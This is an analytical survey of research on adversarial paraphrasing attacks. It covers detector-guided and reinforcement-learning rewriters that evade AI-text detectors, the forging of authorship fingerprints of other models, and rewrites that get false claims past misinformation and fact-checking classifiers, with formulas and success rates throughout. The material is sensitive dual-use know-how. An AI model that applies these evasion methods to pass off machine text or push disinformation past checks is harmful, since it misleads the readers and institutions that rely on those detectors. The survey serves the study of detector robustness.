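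Whether a rewrite succeeds also depends on the classifier's threshold. When Suvanto and colleagues surveyed real parliamentary texts, they labelled an English paragraph only if its score was at least 5 above or below zero, to avoid false accusations. A paragraph with a score of 2.94 would get no label, so the synonyms that failed against the basic classifier would have worked against this stricter version.

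Gemini's rewrite made several structural changes and brought the score below zero, but it was also much shorter. The classifier adds up weights without adjusting for length, so cutting words can lower a high score even if the style stays the same. The original sentence scored about 0.32 per word. Removing half of its words at random would leave a score of around 7, ignoring the classifier's constant term and the pairs broken by the cuts. Shortening probably accounts for part of Gemini's success, and Suvanto and colleagues didn't test a rewrite of the original length.

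Length affects other detectors too. When Shill and Nandi cut RAID texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 0.72 to 0.32. RADAR's rose from 0.24 to 0.74, but RADAR also flagged 61% of human texts of that length. A rewriter that summarises as it paraphrases can therefore raise or lower the score through length alone.

The parliamentary example is only one sentence, and Suvanto and colleagues say that they need more tests before drawing conclusions about paraphrasing in general. Its value is that the arithmetic is visible. If feature i has weight wᵢ and a rewrite changes its value from fᵢ to fᵢ′, then

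change in score = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ′ − fᵢ), while amount changed = Σ |fᵢ′ − fᵢ|.

A measure of how much a text has changed counts every alteration equally. The change in the classifier's score is the sum of the alterations, each multiplied by its feature's weight, so alterations to unimportant features have little effect and those with opposite effects cancel out. A rewriter can replace most of a text and barely change the score if the new wording carries as much weight as the old.

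Neural detectors have no fixed weight for each word, but with them too, changing more of the text does not necessarily move the score further. DIPPER changed more of the RAID texts than the synonyms did but changed Binoculars' detection rate much less. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that TinyStyler's heavy edits even made text easier for Binoculars to detect. How far the score can move under a cap on changed words therefore depends on the detector and on which words the rewriter changes.

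## Rewriting guided by the classifier, with a floor on similarity

Feedback from a detector helps an attacker find rewrites that evade detection and that a language model would rarely produce on its own, even under the same limits on what the model may write.

A rewriter rewarded only for low detector scores may produce garbled text, since such text may score very low and nothing rewards keeping the meaning. Researchers therefore add a control on similarity to the original, which may be an instruction, a penalty during training or a similarity floor, meaning a minimum score. An instruction or a penalty can still be outweighed by the detector score, but an enforced floor rules out any rewrite below the minimum.

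### Choosing words by detector score

The simplest kind of guidance leaves the language model unchanged and uses a detector to choose among its candidate outputs. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, a language model paraphrases a machine-written text one token at a time. At each step, the attack adds each of the model's most likely next tokens to the paraphrase so far, runs the detector on every version and keeps the token that gives the lowest machine score. After "The bridge", for example, the model might rate "was" most likely, but if "shut" gives a lower score, the paraphrase continues with "shut".

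This attack needs only the detector's scores, but with ten candidates per step, a 300-token paraphrase takes 3,000 runs of the detector. An attacker would normally guide the paraphrase with a freely available detector and hope that the result also evades the target detector. The attack's only controls on meaning are an instruction to preserve it and a restriction to fairly likely tokens.

These are detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, when a RoBERTa detector from OpenAI guided the rewriting. The MAGE detector is named after the dataset it was trained on. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the generating model's choice of words.

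| Detector | Untouched | Plain paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| KGW watermark | 100% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Across eight detectors, guided paraphrasing cut the detection rate by an average of 87.88%, compared with 30.27% for plain paraphrasing. These figures average relative reductions, so RADAR's drop of 8 percentage points counts nearly as much as MAGE's drop of 63. The average detection rate was 47% for untouched text, 28% after plain paraphrasing and 8% after guided paraphrasing.

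*Adversarial Paraphrasing* suggests that attacks transfer between detectors because good detectors all learn roughly the same picture of human writing, so text that fools one tends to fool the rest. For likelihood-based detectors, a simpler explanation is that an attack that often passes over the most likely token produces less predictable text, whichever detector guides it. The paper's figures for perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, fit this explanation. Plain paraphrases averaged 9.3, guided ones 14.3 and human texts 15.0. Picking at random from the same candidate tokens would show how much of the effect comes from the detector's guidance.

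GPT-4o rated the guided paraphrases 4.48 out of 5 for quality and the plain ones 4.75. The paper calls the difference statistically insignificant because the error bars overlap, but those bars show how much individual ratings vary, not how uncertain the averages are. With 100 texts in each group, a gap of that size would be nearly three standard errors, so the loss of quality is probably real, though small.

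Later papers test a version of this attack that needs less compute. It writes four complete paraphrases and keeps the one with the lowest detector score. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) found that this lowered the detection rate only from 11.1% to 5.8%, measured on the same RoBERTa detector used to select the paraphrase. If the four paraphrases had independent chances, the detector would catch all four about 0.015% of the time. Paraphrases of the same text evidently tend to succeed or fail together, so a few more tries help much less than independent tries would. Using the detector to choose each token provides hundreds of chances to steer the text.

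### Training through the detector's gradient

An attacker can also train a rewriter once and then use it on any number of texts without querying the detector again. *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains its rewriter using the detector's gradient, which measures how a small change in the detector's input would change its score.

Ordinary text doesn't allow small changes, because a word is either "closed" or "shut" and nothing in between. GradEscape gets around this by giving the detector a blend. If the rewriter assigns a probability of 0.7 to "closed" and 0.3 to "shut", the detector receives

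0.7 × embedding("closed") + 0.3 × embedding("shut").

A slight shift in the probabilities now shifts the detector's score slightly, and training can follow the slope. Meng and colleagues state the goal as making the detector's error for the label "human" as small as possible, subject to

d_syn(x, x′) < T_syn and d_sem(x, x′) < T_sem,

where the two distances measure change in syntax and in meaning. On paper these are constraints like the ones that define a permitted set. In training, Meng and colleagues replace both with penalties that make larger distances more costly. A rewrite beyond the limit then loses some credit, but training doesn't rule it out.

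The GradEscape paper compared attacks at a ROUGE score of 0.9. ROUGE measures how many words or word sequences two texts share, so a score that high allows only light editing. The paper reports that GradEscape evaded detection more often than four other attacks on all four datasets. One of those attacks was a paraphraser with about 80 times as many parameters as GradEscape. This is a good test of which attack works best with few changes, but it provides little evidence about free rewriting, since paraphrasers such as DIPPER are built to make many changes.

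GradEscape needs the detector's architecture and parameters. An attacker who can only send queries has to build a substitute detector first, and Meng and colleagues found that 2,000 queries were enough for an attack 90% as effective. In their tests, the synonym attack TextFooler used 500 to 700 queries per text, so 2,000 would have covered about three or four texts. GradEscape reached an average evasion rate of 0.617 against two commercial detectors, using $10 of queries.

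### Learning from the score alone

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, and it doesn't need the detector's gradient. The rewriter produces several versions of the same text, the detector scores each one, and training makes the rewriter more likely to produce the versions that did better than average. The attacker needs the detector's scores during training but doesn't need to query it afterwards.

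AuthorMist, which David and Gervais published in 2025, is an early rewriter of this kind, trained against a single detector. StealthRL extends the idea to a pair of detectors, a RoBERTa detector and Fast-DetectGPT. Both attacks combine evasion and similarity in one reward. For StealthRL it is

R = r_det + 0.1 × r_sem,

where r_det is 1 minus the detectors' average probability that the text is machine-written, and r_sem is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and the rewrite.

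StealthRL's headline result differs between two versions of the paper. Detection rates here are at 1% false positives, averaged over the detectors.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts tested | 1,000 | 14,656 |
| Detectors | 3 | 4 |
| Detection rate, untouched | 34.4% | 45.0% |
| Detection rate after StealthRL | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Attack success rate | 99.9% | 97.6% |

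The attack did not get noticeably weaker. The later version adds the MAGE detector, which caught 8.9% of the rewrites, while the three original detectors each caught 0.2%. The later success rate is the better one to cite because it includes a strong detector that was not used in training. Both rates overstate the attack's effect because they count texts that would have passed without rewriting, which made up 55% of the machine texts in the later version.

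In the same test, AuthorMist lowered the average detection rate to 20.3% and a plain paraphrase lowered it to 28.4%.

StealthRL's advantage came with a loss of meaning that its reward barely penalized. Average embedding similarity was 0.974 for plain paraphrases and 0.901 for StealthRL's. Because similarity had a weight of 0.1, that difference lowers the reward by only 0.007, which the rewriter can offset by reducing the detectors' average probability by less than one percentage point. Ranganath and Ramesh also used a model that tests whether the original and the rewrite each follow from the other, and it scored plain paraphrases at 0.967 and StealthRL's rewrites at 0.316. A language model rated the quality of StealthRL's writing 2.5 out of 5, against 3.8 for plain paraphrases. Ranganath and Ramesh therefore describe StealthRL as a stress test, not as a paraphraser of equal quality.

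One set of figures in the later version is hard to reconcile with the rest. In a smaller test for selecting a model, StealthRL with these same reward weights had a similarity of 0.973, a quality rating of 4.1 and a detection rate of 5.0% on three detectors. In the full test, its similarity was 0.901, its quality rating 2.5 and its detection rate on the same detectors 0.2%. Ranganath and Ramesh caution against comparing the tests directly, but different texts from the same collection can't easily explain so large a gap. If the figures come from different stages of training, the rewriter that almost always escaped detection was not the one that kept the meaning so well.

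StealthRL also lowered scores further than it needed to. For Binoculars, AUROC on its rewrites was 0.055, so they nearly always scored as less machine-like than real human texts. A detector that flagged unusually low scores instead would get an AUROC of 0.945 on the same texts. The reward keeps rising as the score falls, even long after a text has passed as human, so the rewriter ends up producing texts with scores lower than most people's writing gets.

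### A floor in place of a weight

A fixed weight sets the rate at which a rewriter may trade similarity for evasion. It doesn't set how much similarity will be left at the end, so a researcher has to guess a weight, train the rewriter and see what comes out. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, fix the similarity first and let training find the weight. Their method, DEPO, has the goal

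maximise E[1 − P(x′)] subject to E[BERTScore(x, x′)] ≥ τ.

P(x′) is the detector's probability that the rewrite x′ is machine-written, E is the average over all texts and rewrites, and τ is the similarity floor. BERTScore uses embeddings that reflect context to match each word in one text with the closest word in the other. It gives identical texts a score of 1. A further term in the objective, omitted here, discourages the rewriter from drifting far from the language model it started as.

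To train with a constraint, Wang and colleagues turn it into a price. Write J_det for the average evasion and J_sem for the average similarity. The Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = J_det(θ) + λ (J_sem(θ) − τ), with λ ≥ 0,

where θ stands for the rewriter's parameters. The multiplier λ is the current price of similarity. Training alternates between changing θ to raise L and changing λ by the rule

λ_new = max(0, λ_old − η (average similarity − τ)),

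where η sets the size of the step. Suppose λ is 1.0, η is 0.5 and τ is 0.85. If a group of rewrites has an average similarity of 0.81, λ rises to 1.02, and similarity counts for slightly more in the next round. If the average is 0.87, λ falls to 0.99. Once the floor holds comfortably, the price can drop to zero, and the rewriter then gets no credit for being more faithful than the floor requires.

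The price decides which rewrites training encourages. DEPO compares several rewrites of the same text and standardises each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A rewrite's credit is its standardised evasion plus λ times its standardised similarity. In this invented group, the same three rewrites get opposite treatment at two prices:

| Rewrite | 1 − P(x′) | BERTScore | Credit at λ = 0.5 | Credit at λ = 2 |
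|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 0.9 | 0.80 | +0.61 | −1.22 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 0.1 | 0.90 | −0.61 | +1.22 |

If λ converges, the rewriter is maximising a weighted sum with a fixed weight. Someone who guessed that weight could in principle have reached the same result, so DEPO adds a way of finding it. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that the problem with a penalty has the same solution as the problem with a constraint. The theorem applies when the rewriter can adopt any policy, including random mixtures of policies, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for a neural network trained on a sample of texts.

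### Three floors

Wang and colleagues then varied the floor directly, which few studies of guided rewriting do. They trained DEPO at three values of τ, using the MAGE detector for the reward, and tested each rewriter on 640 machine-written texts. The mean detector reward is the average of 1 − P(x′), so it equals 1 when the detector gives every rewrite a zero probability of being machine-written.

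| Similarity floor | Similarity reached | Mean detector reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.811 | 0.867 |
| 0.85 | 0.858 | 0.707 |
| 0.90 | 0.909 | 0.019 |

Raising the floor from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced evasion modestly, and raising it to 0.90 eliminated nearly all evasion. In the main experiment, plain paraphrases by the same language model had an average BERTScore of 0.854, which is above the middle floor but below the highest. To meet the 0.90 floor, DEPO therefore had to stay closer to the original wording than ordinary paraphrasing does.

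A floor of 0.90 does not make evasion impossible, because it applies to the average similarity and not to each text. Suppose an attacker ran the rewriter trained with a floor of 0.85 on a random 70% of the texts and left the rest unchanged. Unchanged text has a similarity of 1, so the average would be 0.7 × 0.858 + 0.3 × 1, or just over 0.90. The mean detector reward would be about 0.7 × 0.707, or roughly 0.50, compared with 0.019 in the last row.

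The 0.90 floor therefore allowed a far better solution than training found, so the collapse is at least partly a failure of the search. Wang and colleagues did not test a floor on every single text, which would rule out this mixture because each heavily rewritten text would have to pass by itself. Under such a floor, even the best possible search could evade the classifier much less often.

Three data points from one detector also aren't enough to establish a general curve. They don't show where between 0.85 and 0.90 the drop occurs, or whether it would occur at the same place for a detector that relies on different cues.

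### What the floor cost

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues set the similarity floor at 0.85 and tested 1,600 machine-generated texts from the MAGE collection against the MAGE detector. The table gives attack success rates at a 1% false positive rate and at a threshold that flags any text with a machine probability above 0.5.

| Rewriter | BERTScore | Success, 0.5 threshold | Success, 1% false positives |
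|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.7% | 7.8% |
| Direct paraphrase | 0.854 | 3.0% | 27.6% |
| AuthorMist | 0.810 | 5.9% | 32.1% |
| Best of four paraphrases | 0.826 | 9.4% | 48.9% |
| Trained on detector score only | 0.798 | 89.5% | 99.5% |
| Weighted sum, similarity weight 0.1 | 0.805 | 91.3% | 99.4% |
| Weighted sum, similarity weight 0.3 | 0.834 | 76.8% | 95.3% |
| Weighted sum, similarity weight 0.5 | 0.837 | 34.7% | 66.8% |
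| DEPO | 0.857 | 72.5% | 95.7% |

Guidance from the classifier affected success far more than how freely the text could be changed. Direct paraphrasing and DEPO stayed about equally close to the originals, but DEPO succeeded 24 times as often at the 0.5 threshold. Most of the rewrites that evaded the classifier were therefore allowed under a similarity limit that ordinary paraphrasing already meets, but direct paraphrasing seldom produced them.

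How much the similarity floor reduces success depends on the detector's threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, DEPO succeeded 17 percentage points less often than the rewriter trained on the detector score alone. At the threshold that gives 1% false positives, the gap was under four points. A university that wants few false accusations would use something like this stricter threshold, where keeping the text close to the original reduced the attacker's success only slightly.

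The weighted sums gave erratic results. Raising the similarity weight from 0.3 to 0.5 increased BERTScore by only 0.003 and cut success at the 0.5 threshold by more than half. The rewriter with a weight of 0.5 was worse than DEPO on both similarity and evasion, so its training must have stopped well short of the best achievable combination of the two. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed weights don't control similarity precisely. Their results support that, but they tried only three weights between the extremes, and a weight above 0.5 might have met the similarity floor.

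### Which detector gave the reward

The rewriter trained against the MAGE detector also did better than direct paraphrasing against four detectors it had never met. These are success rates on the same collection of texts:

| Detector | Untouched | Direct paraphrase | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 1% | 3% | 73% |
| RoBERTa | 32% | 47% | 58% |
| RADAR | 28% | 26% | 36% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 92% |
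| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 91% |

Paraphrasing alone accounts for part of the transfer. On Binoculars, it raised success from 47% to 74%, and guidance using rewards from a different detector, MAGE, added another 18 percentage points. On MAGE itself, guidance added 70 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues trained a second rewriter on texts from RAID, using the RADAR detector to provide the reward. On RAID texts, it evaded RADAR 95% of the time and the MAGE detector 19% of the time. The rewriter trained against MAGE evaded RADAR 65% of the time and MAGE 86% of the time. They conclude that the detector used for the reward largely determines which detector an attack evades best.

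The MAGE results in that comparison are convincing because the detector missed none of the untouched texts in either test. The RADAR results are less convincing. RADAR missed 10% of untouched texts in one test and 44% in the other, so the samples or thresholds must have differed, and both rewriters raised its miss rate by about the same amount (55 and 51 percentage points). A separate comparison using AUROC supports the conclusion more directly, since each rewriter was most effective against its own detector on both MAGE and RAID texts.

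The choice of guide matters much more here than it would if all good detectors modelled human writing the same way, as *Adversarial Paraphrasing* suggests they do. Most detectors seem to share some cues, probably including predictability, but a good part of what a guided rewriter learns is specific to its guide.

DEPO enforces the similarity floor only during training, so rewrites can fall below it on new kinds of text. The rewriter trained on MAGE texts with a floor of 0.85 had an average BERTScore of 0.825 on machine-written peer reviews. Direct paraphrases of those reviews averaged 0.818, so a floor chosen for one kind of text can be too strict for another.

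Peer reviews also gave the clearest case of a detector that could still separate rewrites from human text. A RoBERTa detector that Wang and colleagues had trained on earlier reviews missed 41% of DEPO's rewrites at a threshold of 0.5, but its AUROC was still about 0.99. The missed rewrites scored below the threshold but mostly still above human reviews, so a lower threshold would have caught most of them.

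### How the similarity measure changes the permitted set

How strict a floor of 0.85 is depends on the similarity measure. Earlier attacks often compared embeddings of whole sentences, but Wang and colleagues chose BERTScore because they expected it to detect small changes that reverse the meaning. To test this, they took rewrites that kept the meaning, corrupted each with one edit, and recorded how far the BERTScore fell and how far the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings from the Sentence-T5 model fell.

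| Corruption | Pairs | Drop in T5 similarity | Drop in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | 15 | 0.50% | 6.11% |
| Changed context | 26 | 1.97% | 5.14% |
| Changed logical relation | 51 | 3.87% | 8.96% |
| Changed logical constraint | 51 | 5.91% | 11.70% |

A role swap might change a sentence in which Nora beat Liam into one in which Liam beat Nora. Both versions contain the same words, and their T5 similarity is 0.997. A floor high enough to exclude this swap would also exclude practically every paraphrase.

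BERTScore drops more, but a floor on it doesn't solve the problem. The Nora and Liam pair has a BERTScore of 0.920, which is above both the 0.85 floor and the strictest floor of 0.90, while ordinary paraphrases average 0.854. A floor high enough to reject the sentence that names the wrong winner would therefore also reject many faithful paraphrases. Wang and colleagues present their test as a diagnostic with only 15 swapped pairs, and they acknowledge that the two measures have different scales. For a floor, the size of the drop matters less than whether false rewrites score below faithful ones, and the test doesn't compare those.

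A BERTScore depends on the language model that supplies the embeddings, so scores computed with different models aren't directly comparable. StealthRL's rewrites averaged 0.868 in Ranganath and Ramesh's test and 0.613 in Wang and colleagues' test. Only the first average meets a floor of 0.85. Some of the gap may come from how Wang and colleagues ran StealthRL, since the one example they print contains only the first sentence of a longer passage.

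Wang and colleagues also had a language model rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well 300 rewrites from each method kept the original meaning. Direct paraphrases averaged 4.96, DEPO's rewrites 4.94, and those of the rewriter trained only on the detector score 4.89. A floor of 4.8 on this rating would have admitted the attack that the BERTScore floor excluded, which succeeded 89.5% of the time.

So DEPO's similarity floor sacrifices some evasion success, mainly to keep the wording closer to the original. It is unclear whether the floor also preserved much more of the meaning. The judge's ratings may have been too high, but if they are roughly right, training on the detector score alone had damaged the meaning much less than a BERTScore of 0.798 suggests.

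### Rewriting towards another model's fingerprint

All these attacks try to move a text away from the label "machine", which is easier than moving it towards a particular label. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, rewrote summaries by one language model so that classifiers would attribute them to another. They had Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same documents, and trained classifiers to tell which of the four had written a summary. The classifiers were right 85.9% of the time on unaltered summaries.

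Their method, ForgePrint, combines selection and training. A larger language model proposes rewrites, and a substitute classifier picks those that have moved furthest towards the target. For a target model T, it measures this by the margin

m(x′) = p(T | x′) − the highest p(y | x′) for any other label y.

The attacker trains a smaller language model on the selected rewrites, then improves it with reinforcement learning. The attacker never queries the classifiers used in the final test and trains the substitute classifier on separate documents.

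The classifier gave ForgePrint's rewrites the intended label 60.8% of the time and a label other than the true one 85.7% of the time. The best of six earlier rewriting methods scored 33.1% and 75.2%. Random guessing among four labels would give 25% and 75%, so the earlier methods had mostly obscured the original fingerprint without imitating the intended one. Counting any wrong label as a success would have hidden this failure to imitate.

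In the last stage of training, Yuan and colleagues rank rewrites by faithfulness first, rather than giving faithfulness a weight or setting a floor on it. A language model places each rewrite on one of three levels of factual accuracy. A rewrite on a higher level always ranks above one on a lower level, and the attribution margin only decides the order within a level. The rewriter can therefore still lose a little accuracy to gain attribution, as long as the rewrite stays on the same level.

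On news summaries, this strict order produced the intended label 70.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best version that ranked rewrites by margin alone. Both versions were equally faithful to the source. The stricter rule didn't weaken the attack, but Yuan and colleagues trained each version only once, so the gain may be due to chance.

Success varied widely with the target. Rewrites meant to imitate Claude were labeled as Claude 70% of the time on news and 5% on scientific papers. Success also depended on the labels available to the classifiers. ForgePrint's rewriter is a Gemma model, and when Yuan and colleagues added a larger Gemma model as a label, success on news fell from 70% to 41%. Adding human writers as a label made no difference. Many of the forgeries had apparently already carried traces of the rewriter, for which the original classifiers had no label. After further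 training on summaries by the larger Gemma model, the rewriter passed them off as the work of a chosen commercial model 68.3% of the time, even with Gemma among the labels.

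## Keeping only the label in misinformation, hate speech and phishing

The claim "Hannah and Her Sisters is an American 1986 film" is true. Changing "1986" to "1987" makes it false, though most similarity measures would rate the two versions as nearly identical. A fact-checking classifier that now rejects the claim is right. The word-substitution attack BERT-Attack made this change in tests reported in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), where a changed verdict counted as a success.

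When a rewrite changes a content classifier's verdict, the new verdict is wrong only if the text is still false, hateful or fraudulent. Requiring a minimum similarity to the original doesn't test that. The real evasion rate is the reported success rate multiplied by the share of successful rewrites that kept their label. To estimate that share, people have to read successful rewrites. A random sample of all rewrites would overestimate it, because rewrites that have lost their label are more likely to change the classifier's verdict.

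A rewrite that keeps the label isn't always useful to the attacker. A false claim about a vaccine could become a false claim about football and keep the label "false", but someone spreading disinformation wants a particular falsehood to get through. Similarly, a phishing email still needs its link or its request for a password.

### High scores for rewrites that lost their meaning

BODEGA is a standard set of tests for attacks on misinformation classifiers. Its tasks include fact-checking and the detection of propaganda, rumours and hyperpartisan news. Each rewrite gets the score

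BODEGA = c × s × l,

where c is 1 if the classifier changed its decision and 0 if it didn't, s is similarity in meaning as estimated by a language model called BLEURT, and l is similarity in spelling. The spelling score depends on how many characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Nothing in the formula depends on the correct label of the rewrite.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading the score can be. BeamAttack ranks the words in a text by their influence on the classifier, then uses a masked language model to propose replacements. It keeps several partly altered versions at once, called a beam, and continues with those that have changed the classifier's score most. Fazla and colleagues also let it delete words. Once it has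 found enough versions that change the classifier's label (usually ten), it returns the one that BLEURT rates closest to the original.

The attack changed the verdict on at least 97% of texts in 13 of 15 tests. On fact-checking, it succeeded every time against a RoBERTa classifier trained to resist attacks. The average meaning score there was 0.84 and the BODEGA score 0.82, its best result against that classifier.

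People then judged a sample of BeamAttack's rewrites as part of a research competition. They found that only 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The whole sample came from the fact-checking task, and 96% of it attacked the same RoBERTa classifier, so BeamAttack may have kept the meaning more often on other tasks. On fact-checking, the real evasion rate was probably much nearer 7% than 100%.

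BeamAttack favors the replacements that move the classifier's score most, even if they are absurd. It inserted "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488. It also replaced "together" with "pants" in a claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together".

### Small edits taken from a larger rewrite

Przybyła and colleagues used a language model to get a wider choice of wording, but kept control over each change. Their attack, TREPAT, splits a text into short fragments and has the model rephrase each one several ways. It then compares each rephrasing with the original and separates the differences into small edits. For example, the model rephrased "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". TREPAT extracted three edits from this:

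- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease"

An attack that swaps one word at a time couldn't make the middle edit. TREPAT tries the edits in different combinations and keeps the five versions that most reduce the probability of the original label. If it runs out of edits, the language model rephrases the best version so far. Przybyła and colleagues also tested a simpler form of TREPAT that submits each rephrasing whole.

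They allowed each attack 50 queries per text, since they estimate that social media sites accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user. These are the success rates against BERT classifiers:

| Task (average length) | BERT-Attack | BeamAttack | TREPAT, small edits | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (24 words) | 34.6% | 24.0% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking (41 words) | 30.9% | 10.1% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
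| Rumours (320 words) | 5.3% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Hyperpartisan news (709 words) | 0% | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

Whole rephrasings changed the classifier's verdict most often on every task. But on propaganda they had the lowest BODEGA score, 0.156, because their spelling score was only 0.46 and their meaning score 0.54. The spelling score penalises any extensive rewording, even if it keeps the label, so ranking attacks by BODEGA favours small edits.

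The cap on queries explains much of TREPAT's lead over the word-level attacks. BERT-Attack first removes each word in turn to see which ones matter, so on a long article it uses all 50 queries before replacing anything. Przybyła and colleagues also tried a version that picks words in random order. It succeeded on 11% of the news articles against BERT and 27.8% against a classifier built on Gemma, a newer language model. Whole rephrasings succeeded on 22.5% against the Gemma classifier.

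BeamAttack's results depend even more on the query cap. The next table compares its results under the cap with those Fazla and colleagues report for BERT classifiers on the same tasks with unlimited queries.

| Task | Success, at most 50 queries | Success, no cap | Average queries, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24% | 98% | 1,373 |
| Fact-checking | 10% | 100% | 1,391 |
| Rumours | 4% | 80% | 10,619 |
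| Hyperpartisan news | 0% | 100% | 4,328 |

The capped tests also used a narrower search, which explains some of the difference. Even so, a word-level attack can go from almost useless to almost always successful with no change in the edits it is allowed to make.

Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful rewrites with those of the best word-level attack on the same texts. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's version as closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. They were less sure that it sounded more natural, and on fact-checking they usually found the word-level version more natural. These comparisons suggest that TREPAT distorts texts less. For example, for the claim that Sleipnir, a horse in Norse myth, has eight legs, TREPAT produced "eight hooves!" and BERT-Attack produced "six legs". But the comparisons don't show how many rewrites kept their label,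 because the better of two rewrites may still change it.

### Persuasive rewrites of factual claims

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, dropped the similarity requirement and checked labels directly. They took true and false claims from FEVER, a collection of short claims to check against sentences from Wikipedia, and FEVEROUS, which has longer claims that may also need tables or lists. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrote each claim with 23 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and deliberate vagueness (which they call obfuscation).

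One of their examples shows why they rejected a similarity floor. The original claim was that Steven Horsford retired as majority leader of the Nevada Senate in 2009, when he actually took up the post that year. The slogan version was "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!" The slogan is still false, but its similarity to the original, measured by BERTScore, is only 0.45.

To check the labels, an annotator read 30 rewrites for each technique alongside the correct evidence, without seeing the original claims. Leite and colleagues discarded the eight techniques that kept the label in 80% of cases or fewer, including appeals to fear, which kept it in only 7%. Across the remaining 15 techniques, 90.2% of the sampled rewrites kept their label, 8.2% could no longer be verified and 1.6% had the opposite label.

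They tested three verifiers, which are classifiers that label a claim true or false. In one condition, the verifier saw only the claim, and in the other it also received the correct evidence. These are the accuracies on FEVER:

| Rewrite | RoBERTa, with evidence | Llama-3-8B, with evidence | Mistral-7B, with evidence | RoBERTa, claim only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.943 | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.814 |
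| Synonyms | 0.845 | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.755 |
| Typos | 0.869 | 0.847 | 0.879 | 0.767 |
| Informal style | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.890 | 0.776 |
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.912 | 0.867 | 0.876 | 0.757 |
| Persuasion, random technique | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Persuasion, worst of 15 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.150 | 0.043 |

When RoBERTa was given evidence, a language model's neutral paraphrases lowered its accuracy by only 3 percentage points, less than random synonym swaps did. Persuasive rewrites by the same language model lowered it by 18 points. Freedom to rephrase therefore had little effect by itself, and how the language model used it mattered much more. People checked only the persuasive rewrites, so some of the accuracy lost to synonym swaps may come from swaps that changed a claim's facts.

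The results were similar on FEVEROUS, where RoBERTa's accuracy with evidence fell from 0.894 to 0.726 under a random technique. A version of Llama-3-8B that wasn't trained on either collection also lost accuracy, so the weakness isn't limited to verifiers trained on these claims. But all three verifiers are small models from 2024 or earlier, and larger current ones may do better.

### Many tries and two kinds of error

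The worst-case figures aren't comparable with the others in the table. For each claim, the worst-case attacker tries all 15 techniques and submits the rewrite that the verifier gets most wrong, whereas the synonym and paraphrase attacks each produce only one version.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error. Someone spreading disinformation wants false claims to pass as true, but the verifier also loses accuracy when it rejects true claims. Leite and colleagues report the two separately for RoBERTa, as shares of the claims it had originally judged correctly:

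| Error | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim passes, random technique | 30.6% | 7.0% | 31.8% | 3.9% |
| False claim passes, worst of 15 | 99.6% | 75.9% | 99.7% | 43.4% |
| True claim rejected, random technique | 21.7% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 44.9% |
| True claim rejected, worst of 15 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

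Providing evidence cut the share of false claims that passed under a randomly chosen technique by more than three-quarters. Without evidence, RoBERTa can rely only on the wording and any facts it learned in training. Slogans got 74% of FEVER's false claims past it without evidence and 7% with evidence.

Evidence also made RoBERTa reject many more true claims after a persuasive technique was applied. When the technique was chosen at random, rejected true claims made up roughly 85% of the new errors on FEVER. Some of these rejections are defensible. One rewrite begins "Everyone is celebrating One Dance as Drake's first number one single", and even if the rest were true, the evidence wouldn't show that everyone was celebrating. Leite and colleagues told the annotator to isolate the central fact, but RoBERTa had no such instruction.

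Repeated tries explain most of the increase from 7.0% to 75.9%. If each of 15 rewrites independently had a 7.0% chance of passing, at least one would pass for 1 − 0.93¹⁵, or 66%, of the claims. On FEVEROUS, the same calculation gives 45%, close to the measured 43.4%. FEVER's 75.9% may be slightly too high, since an accuracy of 0.164 on equal numbers of true and false claims means RoBERTa still detected about a third of the false ones.

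The worst-case attacker also has more chances to find a rewrite that has lost its label. If each rewrite independently has a 90.2% chance of keeping its label, about 79% of claims have at least one rewrite among their 15 that loses it. The annotator checked a random sample of rewrites rather than the successful ones, so it's unclear how often the attacker picked a rewrite that had lost its label.

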